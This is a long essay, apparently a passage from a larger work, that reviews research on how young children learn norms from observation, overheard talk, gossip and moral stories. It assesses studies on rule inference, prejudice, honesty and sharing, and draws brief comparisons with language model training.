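Suppose a playgroup has eight places where a child could eat a snack, four at the table and four on the rug. A new boy sees three snacks eaten, all at the table. If children may eat anywhere, the probability of seeing those three places is (1/8)^3, or 1 in 512. If they may eat only at the table, it is (1/4)^3, or 1 in 64, so the table rule makes what he saw 8 times as probable. If he thought the two rules equally likely beforehand, he should now be about 89% confident that eating on the rug is forbidden, although he has never seen anyone scolded for it. After one snack, the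 odds would have been only 2 to 1 in favor of the table rule.

The formula can also explain a conclusion drawn from one example. If there were eight ways to move a snail shell and a strict rule allowed only one, a single demonstration of that way would favour the rule by 8 to 1. Most adults would still reject the rule, because they start out thinking that rules about moving snail shells are extremely unlikely. Three-year-olds seem to think such rules are much less unlikely.

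The effects of confidence and accident also fit this account, although the psychologists who found them didn't test it. Somebody who handles an object expertly may well be giving an example of an existing practice. A sensible learner should give less weight to an improvised action or a slip of the hand, because neither is an example of a rule.

A learner can use the size principle to judge how narrow a pattern is, but the idea that the pattern is compulsory has to come from somewhere else. People might eat their snacks at the table because of a rule or just because the chairs are comfortable, and the learner would observe the same thing in both cases.

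The philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues applied this reasoning to moral rules in 2016, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*. Many such rules forbid people to cause something bad without requiring them to prevent it. Dropping litter is wrong, for instance, but people usually think walking past somebody else's litter is less bad, and few parents explain the difference. Nichols and colleagues point out that a rule against dropping litter covers fewer violations than a rule against dropping it or leaving it. If all the violations a child comes across are cases of dropping, the size principle favours the narrower rule.

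In one experiment, adults saw examples of people breaking unfamiliar rules. When every example showed somebody causing the forbidden outcome, participants tended to infer a rule against causing it. When some examples showed people merely letting the outcome continue, participants inferred a broader rule that also prohibited this. So adults can learn the scope of a prohibition from a handful of examples. The experiment doesn't establish that young children can do the same, or that people learn their actual moral rules this way.

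### Learning how much other people count

Much of morality consists of trade-offs that are hard to state as prohibitions, such as how much to do for a friend at a stranger's expense. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a mathematical model of how a child might learn to make these trade-offs from other people's choices. They note that children are rarely taught the underlying principles explicitly. More often, in their view, children are rewarded and punished for their own acts and see adults make similar decisions, so the model is meant for a child who gets some direct feedback and observes a lot.

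In the model, each person's utility (the quantity that guides their choices) includes the utilities of others. A simplified version is

U_i = R_i + Σ w_ij U_j

Here R_i is person i's own welfare, U_j is the utility of another person j, and w_ij is the weight that i gives to j. Learning morals then largely means learning the right weights.

Suppose a father has one biscuit left. His daughter has already had several, and a visiting child, who has had none, would enjoy it twice as much. If he gives it to his daughter anyway, and nothing else is at stake, he must care about her welfare more than twice as much as the visitor's. If he gives it to the visitor, he probably cares about his daughter's welfare less than twice as much as the visitor's. A single choice is weak evidence, since he may have been tired or may not have noticed who was hungry, but an observer who sees him make a dozen such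 choices can estimate fairly well how much he cares about one child relative to the other.

The model's learner assumes that people apply general principles, such as favouring relatives or members of their own group, and infers how strongly they hold each one, rather than estimating a separate weight for every pair of people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use hierarchical Bayesian inference, which estimates the general principles and the particular cases together, so a few observations in one situation improve predictions in all the others. The learner can then predict how the father would treat a cousin it has never seen him meet.

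A child who has worked out the father's weights doesn't yet have weights of its own. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two motives for acquiring them. Under external alignment, learners move their own weights towards those of people they already value. Under internal alignment, they adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. For example, a child who has been taught to distrust a neighbouring group but makes a friend there may come to care more about the whole group.

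Much of the learning depends on these motives, which the model assumes. It also assumes some inborn concern for others, because its authors think that the capacity and inclination to give other people's welfare some weight are part of a universal human core. Their simulations show that this kind of learning is possible from sparse examples, but not whether children's minds work this way.

### What about harm and fairness?

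Nearly all the rules in the experiments with Max concern games and toys. The rule that one should dax with a bat isn't really important, and children might learn it quite differently from the rule that one shouldn't hurt people.

Three-year-olds enforce rules against harm. *Three-year-old children intervene in third-party moral transgressions* (Vaish, Missana and Tomasello, 2011) describes an experiment in which a child and two puppets each made a picture or a clay sculpture. One puppet left the room, and the other destroyed the absent puppet's work. Children protested and tried to intervene, although their own work was safe and the victim wasn't there to complain. Schmidt and Rakoczy review similar findings on theft and unequal sharing.

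Young children treat moral rules differently from the rules of games. Josephs and Rakoczy (2016), in *Young children think you can opt out of social-conventional but not moral practices*, studied 48 three-year-olds and found that they let a puppet out of a conventional rule if it didn't want to take part, but not out of a moral one. In other research, children criticized members of their own group more than outsiders for breaking the rules of a game, but protested against harm equally whoever caused it. They were also more forgiving of a wrongdoer who had no choice. Such direct comparisons are fairly rare, though. *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norms violations* found only two earlier studies that had systematically compared children's spontaneous reactions to harm and to broken rules.

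None of this shows how the children learned that destroying a picture is wrong. Daxing is useful to researchers because no child has heard of it before, so whatever a child knows about it must come from the experiment. But three-year-olds already have firm views on breaking other people's things, which they could have got from watching others, being scolded, having their own things broken, or some inborn dislike of harm. There is good evidence that children infer conventions from unexplained conduct. There is also good evidence that they have moral norms early, but much less about where they got them.

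The nearest thing to a test with new moral rules is *Preschoolers agree to and enforce prosocial but not selfish sharing norms* (2021), which suggests that children don't accept every norm proposed to them. One puppet proposed giving away half of what one had, and another proposed giving nothing. Five-year-olds rejected the selfish proposal more often. They protested when somebody broke the generous norm, but didn't enforce the selfish one. Three-year-olds didn't distinguish between the proposals. So by age five, children's existing beliefs about sharing influence which new norms they adopt, and a bad example may affect them less than a neutral one.

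### An instinct for norms or a product of culture

Tomasello and many of his colleagues believe that people have an evolved capacity for this kind of learning. In an account by Li, whose dissertation Tomasello supervised, human ancestors began to depend on cooperation for survival some 400,000 years ago. This favoured individuals who could share goals and knowledge with a partner and had expectations about how partners should treat each other. As groups grew larger, these expectations became the norms of a whole culture. Schmidt and Tomasello, in *Young Children Enforce Social Norms*, explain children's protests partly by their identification with their group.

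Schmidt and Rakoczy describe an experiment in which chimpanzees took revenge on a thief who had stolen their food, but did nothing when the victim was another chimpanzee. Chimpanzees apparently don't defend others' interests, as a three-year-old does when protecting an absent puppet's drawing. This difference offers some support for the idea that people inherit a special capacity for norms, but doesn't establish it, because people also differ from chimpanzees in how much they learn from each other.

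Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, takes the opposite side. In *Is morality a gadget?* (2019), she argues that moral psychologists are too quick to call an ability innate because it appears early, even though infants learn so well. She distinguishes between what children inherit through their genes, what they discover through their own experience, and culture, the information they inherit by learning from other people. In West Africa, for example, people prepare bitter manioc by a long process of grating, washing and boiling. Someone who tried to discover it alone would probably die of cyanide poisoning first.

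Heyes uses "gadget" to mean a mental ability that children put together from general-purpose parts through contact with other people, the way they learn to read. Heyes doesn't claim to have shown that morality is a gadget, and admits to having failed so far to find out. Part of the difficulty is that learning *from* people is easy to confuse with learning *about* them. A girl who notices that children cry when she grabs their trucks has learned something about children, and could have learned it even if no adult had any opinion about grabbing. If she picks up her father's disapproval from his voice, she has learned it from him, because he already had the attitude she acquires. He needn't have meant to teach her. Heyes writes of adults "leaking" their morality through their emotions and choice of words.

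In a later article, *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) divides the psychology of norms into two layers. The first consists of inherited, automatic processes that people share with many other animals and that aren't specialized for norms. The second consists of explicit thinking about rules, which children learn from their culture. On this view, the child who tells Max "It does not go like this!" may be using a way of talking that adults have modelled for three years.

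In *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology* (2023), the philosopher Jonathan Birch accepts the cultural part of Heyes's account, but he finds its picture of the automatic processes too minimal and puts emotion at the centre. Heyes had argued in 2019 that emotional reactions to other people are easy to change by learning. In a 1982 experiment, adults playing a game saw another person smile while they themselves grimaced, or the reverse. After only 16 such occasions, they were more likely than other people to grimace at a smile. The experiment shows that learning can alter such reactions in adults, but not that learning originally produced them.

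The protest experiments can't settle whether children turn patterns into obligations through a specialized human instinct or through general learning and culture, since both sides expect a three-year-old to protest. Schmidt and Rakoczy concede that most of the theories are too vague to yield competing predictions, and would like rival researchers to design experiments together and compare children in different cultures. The children in the experiments of 2008 and 2011 all came from German daycare centres, where they had presumably heard a great deal about how things are done. Heyes argues that laboratory experiments and computer models can only show how children could learn morality, and that finding out how they do learn it will require watching them in everyday life. The answer also matters for the comparison with language models. If children rely on a specialized instinct, a system without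 it might learn the same patterns but not treat them as obligations. If general learning and culture are enough, lacking the instinct would not be an obstacle.

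## What do children learn from talk that is not addressed to them?

Adults spend much of the day talking to each other while children are within earshot. The boy whose mother complained about a colleague who stole credit heard a moral opinion that she hadn't meant for him. Such talk is probably the part of a child's experience most like the text that people write for one another. But a child might not be listening, or might not understand enough to learn anything. Most of the early research on overheard talk studied word learning, which is easier to test than moral learning.

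### Words and facts

In *Learning Words through Overhearing* (2001), Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan taught two-year-olds a made-up name, "toma", for an unfamiliar object. An experimenter hid four odd objects, such as a wallpaper roller and a strange yo-yo, in four buckets, and used the word nine times while looking for one of them. Half of the children played this game with her, while the other half sat a few feet away as she played it with another adult and ignored them. She later asked each child to give her the toma. She also asked for their favourite object, to check whether children were simply handing over whatever they liked best.

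Children of about two and a half learned the object's name equally well whether they were taught it directly or overheard it, and the same was true of a made-up verb. Children who had just turned two also learned the object's name by overhearing, but the results for verbs were unclear. Each group had only 12 or 16 children, so the experiments could have missed a modest advantage for direct teaching. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the children also had little else to attend to. In later work, summarized in *Analyzing the effect of sibling number on input and output*, two-year-olds learned an object's name by overhearing even while they were busy with something else.

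Foushee, Srinivasan and Xu (2020) made the task more like everyday life by having children overhear one side of a phone call about toys in front of them. Children aged four and a half to six learned both new words and new facts about the toys. The younger children, aged three to four and a half, learned the facts but not the words, and hearing both sides of the call over a speakerphone didn't help. The way children handled the toys suggested that the older ones were better at dividing their attention between the toys and the voice.

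The facts children overhear are probably more relevant to moral learning than the words are. To learn a new word from a phone call, a child has to work out which of several things the speaker means, but a child who hears that somebody stole a bicycle usually already knows what stealing and bicycles are.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that even babies learn by overhearing. In *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) studied Tseltal Maya families in southern Mexico, whose mothers carry their infants on their backs for most of the day and seldom talk to them. Tseltal adults greet each other with honorifics that depend on the other person's age and sex. Nobody addresses babies with these words, so a baby who understands them must have learned them from other people's greetings.

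Infants aged 5 to 15 months saw two faces, such as an old woman and a young man, while their mothers closed their eyes and said the honorific for one of them. After the infants heard it, the odds of their looking at the matching face rose by about 30%. A simpler analysis of each infant's average found an effect in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant. The study had only about 20 infants, so the evidence is suggestive.

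How much children learn this way is less clear. Foushee and Srinivasan point out that most laboratory studies made overhearing artificially easy by repeating and stressing a single word. They also note that the amount of speech addressed to children predicts how fast their vocabulary grows, but that nobody has found the same for the amount of speech they could overhear. Who is speaking may matter, though. According to *Beyond adult speech*, a 2026 review, overheard speech from other children predicts what a child says better than overheard speech from adults does.

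### Overheard praise

*Young children are more likely to cheat after overhearing that a classmate is smart* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment on whether overheard remarks affect moral behaviour. Three- and five-year-olds played a guessing game in which they could cheat by peeking at a hidden card. Some of them first overheard an adult say that a child who had played earlier was smart. Five-year-olds who overheard this cheated more than those who hadn't, but it made no difference to the three-year-olds.

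The five-year-olds presumably gathered from the remark that the adult admired clever children, and peeking was an easy way to look clever. By about that age, children take easy success as a sign of ability, which may be why the remark affected the five-year-olds but not the younger children. Nobody had spoken in favour of cheating, and the remark was kind and honest, but the children drew a conclusion from it that the adult would not have wanted.

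Praise for what a child does seems to have more predictable effects than praise for what a child is like. In a set of experiments with 440 Chinese five- and six-year-olds, children who overheard an adult praise another child for asking questions asked twice as many questions as children who overheard a neutral remark. Overhearing criticism of the other child for asking questions halved the number. Comments about what the other child was like, or about how good the questions were, didn't have these effects.

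Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2020) studied something closer to a moral norm. In their first experiment, 120 children overheard two adults discuss another child's act of generosity. The adults either praised or criticized it, and presented their opinion as one that many people shared. The older children, who were nearly six on average, were more generous if they had heard praise rather than criticism. Since every child heard one or the other, this comparison can't show whether the praise encouraged children to give or the criticism discouraged them.

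### Nine seconds about the Gearoos

The most detailed experiments concern prejudice. Lane, Conder and Rottman (2019), in *The Influence of Direct and Overheard Messages on Children's Attitudes*, tested 99 children aged four to nine in Nashville. During a search for hidden objects in a picture, an experimenter told a third of the children directly that an invented people, called Gearoos or Flurps, were really bad people with disgusting food, weird clothes and an ugly language. For another third, she answered her phone, turned to one side and said the same thing to an imaginary caller. The message lasted about nine seconds. The remaining children heard nothing about the group.

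She then left, and a different experimenter asked whether the child would like to be friends with a Gearoo. Each group had 33 children. Of those who had heard nothing, 22 said yes (67%), compared with 13 of those who had overheard the remarks (39%) and 7 of those the first experimenter had addressed directly (21%). Children also rated how good the Gearoos were on a scale from 0 to 1. Overhearing the remarks lowered this rating by 0.22, and hearing them directly lowered it by 0.39. On both measures, the overheard remarks had a bit more than half the effect of the direct ones.

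Nearly all the children looked at the experimenter while she was supposedly on the phone, so they were paying attention. In an earlier, smaller experiment, she walked to a corner of the room to take the call, and the overheard remarks had little effect. Lane and colleagues suggest that those children may not have heard her as well, or may have thought she wanted privacy.

The children who overheard the remarks became less friendly towards Gearoos, but the remarks had no measurable effect on whether they thought it was all right to tease a Gearoo child or steal the child's crackers, even if no school rule forbade it. Older children were more accepting of such acts than younger ones, but that was equally true of children who had heard nothing bad about the group.

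Conder and Lane (2020), in *Overhearing Brief Negative Messages has Lasting Effects on Children's Attitudes*, tested whether this would work with a stranger as the speaker and whether the effect would last. The 121 children in their analysis, aged about four to nine, were busy with a picture game when a video call came in on the experimenter's laptop. The caller, either a woman or a seven-year-old girl, made the same sort of remarks for about ten seconds. Other children overheard the same call without the remarks. About two weeks later, a new experimenter repeated all the questions without mentioning the call.

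The remarks made no difference to the youngest children. From the age of six, children who had overheard them rated the group as less good, and from seven they were also less willing to be friends with a member of it. The gap in goodness ratings was practically zero at five and grew by about 0.08 of the scale per year, which puts it at roughly a quarter of the scale by eight. These effects had not measurably faded after two weeks. The effect on how far from themselves the children drew a member of the group was detectable only at the second session.

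The results for younger children differ between the two experiments. In the first, even four- and five-year-olds were less inclined to befriend a Gearoo after overhearing the remarks. The difference may be that the speaker was in the room and had been playing with them, whereas the caller was a stranger on a laptop. (Praise for a confession, similarly, made a difference in person but not on video.)

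The six-year-olds in the second experiment called the group bad but were still as willing as other children to be friends with its members. Conder and Lane suggest that younger children may treat such a remark as a "non-personal factoid", which they can repeat but which doesn't yet affect what they want to do.

Even the older children didn't act on their opinion when sharing. Children gave a Gearoo child about four of their ten stickers at the first session and three and a half at the second, whatever they had overheard. This might be because they could keep the rest, and most children like stickers.

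### What gossip carries

Psychologists use "gossip" to mean talk, malicious or not, about the reputation of somebody who isn't there. Lane and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about two-thirds of their conversation on social matters, so children who can hear adults talking will hear a lot of it.

A child who is told "Give it back" learns what to do with one toy truck. A boy who overhears his mother complain that a colleague took credit for someone else's work learns that she thinks this was shabby, and perhaps also why, if she mentions that the other person had worked late for a month on the project. From that reason, he could work out for himself that putting his own name on another child's drawing would be just as shabby. He also learns that the rule applies to adults, and that people can lose others' good opinion without knowing it.

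Adults may also be franker when they aren't talking to a child. Conder and Lane note that parents mostly say neutral or positive things to their children about other social groups. Yet children's attitudes resemble their parents', with correlations of about 0.35 to 0.40 among eight- to eleven-year-olds in research that Lane and colleagues cite. One explanation is that parents express their real views to other people while their children are listening. But parents and children also live in the same neighbourhood and watch the same television, so they could have picked up the same views separately.

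Each experiment on overhearing included only part of what gossip can convey. In the Gearoo experiment, children overheard a verdict and some complaints about food and clothes, but nothing about what any Gearoo had done. In the generosity experiment, children heard about a case and what people thought of it, but they surely knew already that sharing is nice. A better test of whether gossip teaches norms would use an unfamiliar kind of wrongdoing and include people's reasons for objecting to it.

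Children do use gossip to judge individuals. In *The impact of positive and negative testimony on children's attitudes toward others* (2021), five- and seven-year-olds heard something good or bad about a puppet, then rated how good the puppet was and decided how to share out rewards. According to the summary in *Children are sensitive to the number of sources when relying on gossip*, seven-year-olds' ratings reflected both good and bad reports, while five-year-olds' reflected only bad ones. When sharing out rewards, the seven-year-olds took account of bad reports and the five-year-olds ignored both kinds. As in the experiment with the video call, younger children accepted a verdict but didn't act on it.

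Children don't believe everything they hear. *Trust tangles*, a 2026 study, reports that five-year-olds consider the gossiper's reputation. Five is also the youngest age at which researchers have found children gossiping themselves. By the time they start school, then, many children can share judgments about other people as well as listen to them.

### Children who miss the talk around them

If overheard talk is important, children who miss most of it should be at a disadvantage. Most deaf children have hearing parents, who can face the child and speak clearly or sign, but the child will still miss much of what the parents say to each other over dinner. A deaf child whose parents sign to each other can watch their conversations.

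Researchers have mostly compared these children on theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own thoughts and feelings. A standard test is the false-belief task. A girl hides her truck under the rug and leaves the room, and her brother moves it to a cupboard. A child who understands false beliefs expects her to look under the rug.

Deaf children with hearing parents tend to pass such tests late. *Training deaf college students to improve their theory of mind* cites evidence that some delay can last until age 12 or 13, and that deaf people with deaf parents may catch up with hearing people. It suggests the difference arises because deaf people with hearing parents get less conversation at home. Hearing devices don't necessarily close the gap. In *Theory of Mind and Parental Mental-State Talk in Children with CIs*, deaf children who received cochlear implants by 20 months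 still scored lower than hearing children on all three scales of a questionnaire their parents filled in.

*Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* (2020) compared children who were all fluent in American Sign Language. Twelve of them had first encountered it late, some by as much as seven years. A brain region that responds to stories about people's thoughts was less selective in these 12 than in native signers of the same age. It resembled the same region in younger children who had used language for about as long.

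All this fits the idea that children need to follow other people's conversations to understand other minds. However, besides missing overheard talk, deaf children with hearing parents may get less direct conversation that they can fully understand, and they often learn language years late. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes research in which deaf children's vocabulary and grasp of certain sentences predicted their understanding of false beliefs, even on tasks that needed very few words. A general delay in language could therefore explain the results without any special role for overhearing.

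To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study children who sign well for their age but have missed a lot of surrounding talk. *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children* (Holmer, Heimann and Rudner, 2016) found a delay in theory of mind among 13 Swedish children whose sign language was appropriate for their age. This is evidence that language skill isn't the whole explanation, but the sample is tiny, and the study didn't isolate the effect of what the children had missed at home.

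Some results also go against the expected pattern. In a study described in *The Interplay Between Theory of Mind and Social Emotional Functioning in Adolescents*, 94 deaf university students did worse than hearing students at understanding sarcasm and complicated deceptions, although their language was good enough for university. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a 2025 review, reports that native signers in a study with the same kinds of test did no better than other deaf participants, despite their early access to sign language. According to the review, these results may be unreliable because there were few native signers, the test was probably a written one, and the analysis included people who had failed the control questions. Martín, Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals*, add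 that earlier diagnosis and better devices may have narrowed the gap between deaf and hearing people since the older studies.

Much less is known about deaf children's moral judgement. A delay in theory of mind could plausibly affect it, since a child who can't tell what somebody believed will find it hard to distinguish a girl who took another child's truck by mistake from one who stole it. But a child can know that stealing is wrong without reasoning well about false beliefs, so the evidence on theory of mind doesn't show that children who miss overheard talk learn fewer moral norms.

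### Good and bad lessons

Children can pick up a prejudice or a reason to be generous from an overheard remark. In the experiments on asking questions, praise doubled a behaviour and criticism halved it, so neither had an obviously stronger effect. Nobody has tested whether children are more receptive to good norms than bad ones when they overhear them.

The studies also mostly measure attitudes that children express or single choices they make, usually a few minutes after the remark. The two-week follow-up is unusually long for this research. The experiments on prejudice used invented groups, partly because it would be unethical to turn children against real people. The children therefore knew nothing about the groups that could contradict what they heard. At home, a child may hear an uncle insult the neighbours but play happily with their children the next day.

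Parents will also find it hard to correct what they don't know their child has heard. Just after the video call, only 7% of the children said they had ever heard of the group, although the experimenter had mentioned it by name in every version of the call. Two weeks later, 56% told a different experimenter that they had. Perhaps the children at first thought the question was about the time before the session, or didn't want to admit they had been listening.

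## Do stories change how children behave?

Adults choose most of the stories that small children hear, often for the lesson. A picture book about a fox that steals a cheese and loses its friends shows an offence and its consequence, and usually includes someone's opinion of both. If children are more willing to confess after watching an adult praise a classmate for confessing, they might also be more willing after hearing a story in which a character is praised for it.

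### George Washington and Pinocchio

Lee, Talwar and colleagues tested this in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014) with 268 Canadian children aged three to seven, using the same guessing game as the research on confession. The toy's sound was music from a greeting card, so nobody could have guessed it. The experimenter said she had left a storybook in her car and went out for a minute. A hidden camera recorded 198 of the children peeking, including 42 of the 48 three-year-olds.

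When she came back, she covered the toy with a cloth and read the child one of four stories:

- In "Pinocchio", a puppet's nose grows every time he lies.
- In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody believes him when a wolf really comes, and it eats him and his sheep.
- In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", George admits to his father that he cut down the tree, and his father praises his honesty. (The episode is almost certainly made up.)
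- "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying, served as the neutral story.

She then asked whether the child had peeked. Any peeking had happened before the story began, so the story could affect only the child's answer.

Lee and colleagues expected all three moral stories to work, and thought the wolf might make a special impression on children old enough to understand death. Only the Washington story made a clear difference. About half of the peekers who heard it confessed, compared with around 30% of those who heard about the tortoise, according to figures in Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*. Lee and colleagues describe the children who heard about Washington as more than three times less likely to lie, but this treats an odds ratio of 3.13 as a ratio of probabilities. Lying fell from about 70% to 50%,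 a much more modest difference, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues read 60 other children a version with a different ending. George denies cutting down the tree, and when his father finds out, he takes away George's axe and tells him how disappointed he is. Children who heard this version were not measurably more honest than those who heard about the tortoise. The researchers conclude that the original story worked because of the praise.

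The evidence for that conclusion is a bit weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared each version with the tortoise story but reported no direct comparison between the two endings. Sai and colleagues did compare praise and punishment directly, using Chinese stories and 108 five- and six-year-olds, all of whom had peeked. In one story, a boy confesses to picking his uncle's flowers and his uncle praises him. In another, a boy lies about how he peeled walnuts and his father punishes him. Thirty-six children heard each of these stories, and another 36 heard an unrelated one. Thirteen confessed after the praise story, 5 after the punishment story and 3 after the unrelated story. The difference between praise and punishment was only just statistically significant.

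### Why praise might work where punishment doesn't

In Bandura's 1965 experiment, children who saw an adult punished for attacking a doll were less likely to copy the attack, so it is odd that punishment in a story had so little effect. This is probably because a child can easily avoid hitting a doll, while a child who has already peeked has to admit it to avoid lying.

Many young children expect trouble if they own up. Butean (2020), in *Deception and attitudes toward deception*, asked Romanian children aged three to six what a mother would do if a child confessed to accidentally spilling a glass of water on the carpet. Of the 230 who answered, 75% expected something unpleasant, mostly punishment. Yet 69% of their parents thought their own child would expect praise or at least no trouble.

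Suppose that a child expects confessing to cost c. Lying will cost p if the lie comes out, which the child thinks will happen with probability q. A child who only wanted to stay out of trouble would confess if

c < q × p

The experimenter was out of the room when the child peeked, so the child probably thinks the chance of being caught in a lie (q) is low. Say that q is 0.05, the punishment for a lie that is caught (p) is 10, and the punishment for confessing (c) is 4. The expected punishment for lying is then 0.5, so lying is clearly the better option. A story that frightens the child into doubling p raises this only to 1. But a story in which a boy destroys a tree, admits it and gets praised suggests that c may be close to zero, which would make confessing the better option. The story of Pinocchio ought to raise q, but only for a child who believes that lying makes real noses grow. Nobody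 has tested this account in these terms, and children presumably care about more than avoiding punishment.

Lee and colleagues' simpler explanation is that young children want to please adults and the Washington story shows them how. If that were all, telling children that honesty would please the adult should work about as well. Sai and colleagues tried this in their second experiment. When the experimenter said only that she would be happy if the child told the truth, 5 of 35 children who had peeked confessed, compared with 13 of 35 when she said it after reading the story about the flowers. The story may have helped because the boy in it was praised even though he had done something wrong, while the experimenter didn't say what would happen to a child who had peeked. However, the children who heard only the remark also had less time between peeking and answering, so the difference may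 not be due to the story alone.

Under either explanation, children may learn from the story how adults react to a confession without coming to care more about honesty. Ellie, similarly, left the make-up alone only to avoid a scolding.

### Being told to copy George

Lee's experimenter also told the children who heard the George Washington story that she wanted them to be like him and tell her the truth. She told those who heard "Pinocchio" or the wolf story *not* to be like the main character, which gave them an example to avoid but none to follow.

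*An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty* (Ding, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that, among 383 children aged three to six, stories increased honesty only when the experimenter encouraged the children to be like the protagonist. The encouragement may have mattered more than the story. If so, the effect came partly from an instruction to the child and shouldn't count entirely as observational learning. But Sai and colleagues gave no such encouragement and still found an effect, so children can sometimes apply a story without help.

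### Attempts to repeat the result

Butean repeated Lee's second experiment with 296 Romanian children, replacing George Washington with a prince. Of the 222 peekers who gave a clear answer, 49% confessed, and which story they had heard made no measurable difference. The experiment was larger than the original, so its result is hard to dismiss. It also illustrated the gap between knowing a norm and following it. After the game, 86% of children said that the child who had spilled the water would tell the mother, although about half of the peekers had just lied to the experimenter.

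Singaporean researchers found that fables with animal characters affected the honesty of three- and four-year-olds but not of five- and six-year-olds, according to the National University of Singapore's *Tails of truth* (2025). Sai and colleagues attribute the result for the older children to the comparison group, which confessed so often that a story could do little to raise the rate.

Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour in Children*, used the original stories with 160 Chinese schoolchildren aged 7 to 11, and gave another 50 the Washington story with the unhappy ending. Stories that praised honesty helped again, except among 11-year-olds, who were nearly all honest anyway. They also counted children as honest if they truthfully said they hadn't peeked. Their percentages are therefore higher than in the other experiments,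 and the percentages could differ between groups just because more children in one group happened to resist the toy.

A Turkish experiment found the opposite pattern, with only "Pinocchio" clearly reducing lying. In *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?* (Aydin, 2024; not the Aydin who writes about raising AI models), 176 four- and five-year-olds heard either a story or no story before the guessing game. Aydin suggests that young children notice visible consequences, such as a growing nose, and that Turkish children already know Pinocchio well.

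The table shows the percentage of children whom each experiment counted as truthful:

| Children | Honesty praised | Lying punished | Neutral story or no story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 3–7 | about 50% | no clear change | about 30% |
| China, 5–6 | 36% | 14% | 8% |
| China, 7–11 | 79% | 60% (Washington, changed ending) | 43% |
| Turkey, 4–5 | 50% | 72% (Pinocchio), 56% (wolf) | 38% |
| Romania, 3–6 | no clear change | no clear change | 49% across all three stories |

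The order of events may help explain the Turkish result. A child who hears about Pinocchio before the game might decide not to peek, and would then have nothing to lie about. Aydin divides all 176 children into those who told the truth and those who lied, with no separate category for children who never peeked, although about a quarter of the children in Canada didn't peek. So "Pinocchio" might have reduced cheating, lying or both.

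Praise for honesty probably has some effect in the right circumstances, but the Romanian result means one can't count on it. The evidence on punishment is less consistent than the original experiment suggested. Even the 60% in the second Chinese experiment could reflect a real improvement that the sample was too small to establish.

Butean asked 59 Romanian parents about the lies they told their children to make them behave. The most common, which 78% admitted to, was that a child's nose grows when the child lies, as Pinocchio's does.

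### Sharing stickers

Stories about sharing have a similar record. In 2018, Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea of the University of Toronto let children aged four to six give away stickers before and after hearing a picture book. One version was about a child who learned to share, and another told the same story about a raccoon. The university's *Choosing Dora over Franklin* reports that children shared more after the book with human characters, and less after the one with animals. Most of the children thought the animals weren't like people, but those who saw human characteristics in them shared more after the animal book.

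One possible explanation is that children understand a story less well when it is about animals. Another is that they understand it but don't think it applies to them. *Storybook Characters' Influence on Story Comprehension* offers some support for the first. In that experiment, 108 four- and five-year-olds answered questions about a story better when its characters were people than when they were animals with names like "fox", although they liked the animals more.

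The advantage of human characters may not be reliable. In *The Animals in Moral Tales*, Russell and Cain (2022) read 179 children aged three to seven a book about either sharing or being busy, with either human or animal characters. Children gave away more stickers than before, whichever of the four books they heard, and the book about people sharing did not increase giving more than the others. Without the books about being busy for comparison, the sharing story would have seemed to make the children more generous.

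Making the hero even more like the child doesn't seem to help much either. In *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, Kruse, Faller and Read (2020) superficially personalized a story about sharing. Children who heard it understood the story no better and shared no more than those who heard the other books.

Yao and Enright (2018) found more encouraging results when they read stories to 108 kindergarteners. The children shared more after hearing about either a generous character who did well or a selfish one who came to a bad end. Punishment helped in this study, possibly because giving up a few stickers is easier than confessing to an adult, but praise or reward again had the larger effect.

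### The right way to divide wood

Most of these experiments encourage children to do something they already think is good. In *The moral, or the story?*, Rottman, Zizik and colleagues (2020) tried to change what six- to eight-year-olds thought was fair. Each child first heard about two other children, one of whom had done three times as much of a task as the other, and then divided eight prizes between them. Some children gave four to each, while others gave more to the one who had done more.

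The experimenter then read 70 of the children a story about beavers that divided their wood the way the child had just divided the prizes. The beavers realized that the other way was better and unanimously switched to it. When the children later divided prizes again, 16 of the 70 (23%) switched too. But of 32 other children who heard only facts about beavers, such as that they have see-through eyelids, 7 (22%) switched, so the story's moral evidently had no effect.

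The children had understood the story, though. When the experimenter asked how beavers should divide their wood, 77% gave the answer the book recommended. They had learned a rule about beavers but didn't apply it to children with stickers. This failure to generalize also concerns developers who train AI models on stories about well-behaved AIs.

A direct statement of 59 words worked much better. The experimenter told children that there was a much better way to divide up stickers, and explained why. In a final experiment, Rottman and colleagues wrote a storybook about a situation like the one the children faced, and told other children the same things directly. Both methods changed how children divided the prizes, and the change was still there several weeks later. So a story can have a lasting effect on what a child thinks is fair, if the child can easily see how it applies.

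### Missing the moral

Adults often overestimate how well children can work out the moral of a story. In 1999, Darcia Narvaez and colleagues gave moral stories to third-graders, fifth-graders and adults and tested whether they could identify the lesson, for example by recognizing another story with the same lesson. The younger children did worse, even after the researchers allowed for differences in reading comprehension. A child can remember what happened in a story and still miss its lesson.

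Children sometimes take the wrong lesson from a story. Rottman and colleagues describe an experiment by Marie-Louise Mares and Emily Acosta, who showed kindergarteners a television episode about a three-legged dog. The episode was meant to teach tolerance of people with disabilities, but most of the children thought it was about dogs, and some became less tolerant of disabled people. A story about overcoming a prejudice usually has to show the prejudice first, and a child who doesn't follow the ending may remember mainly the prejudice.

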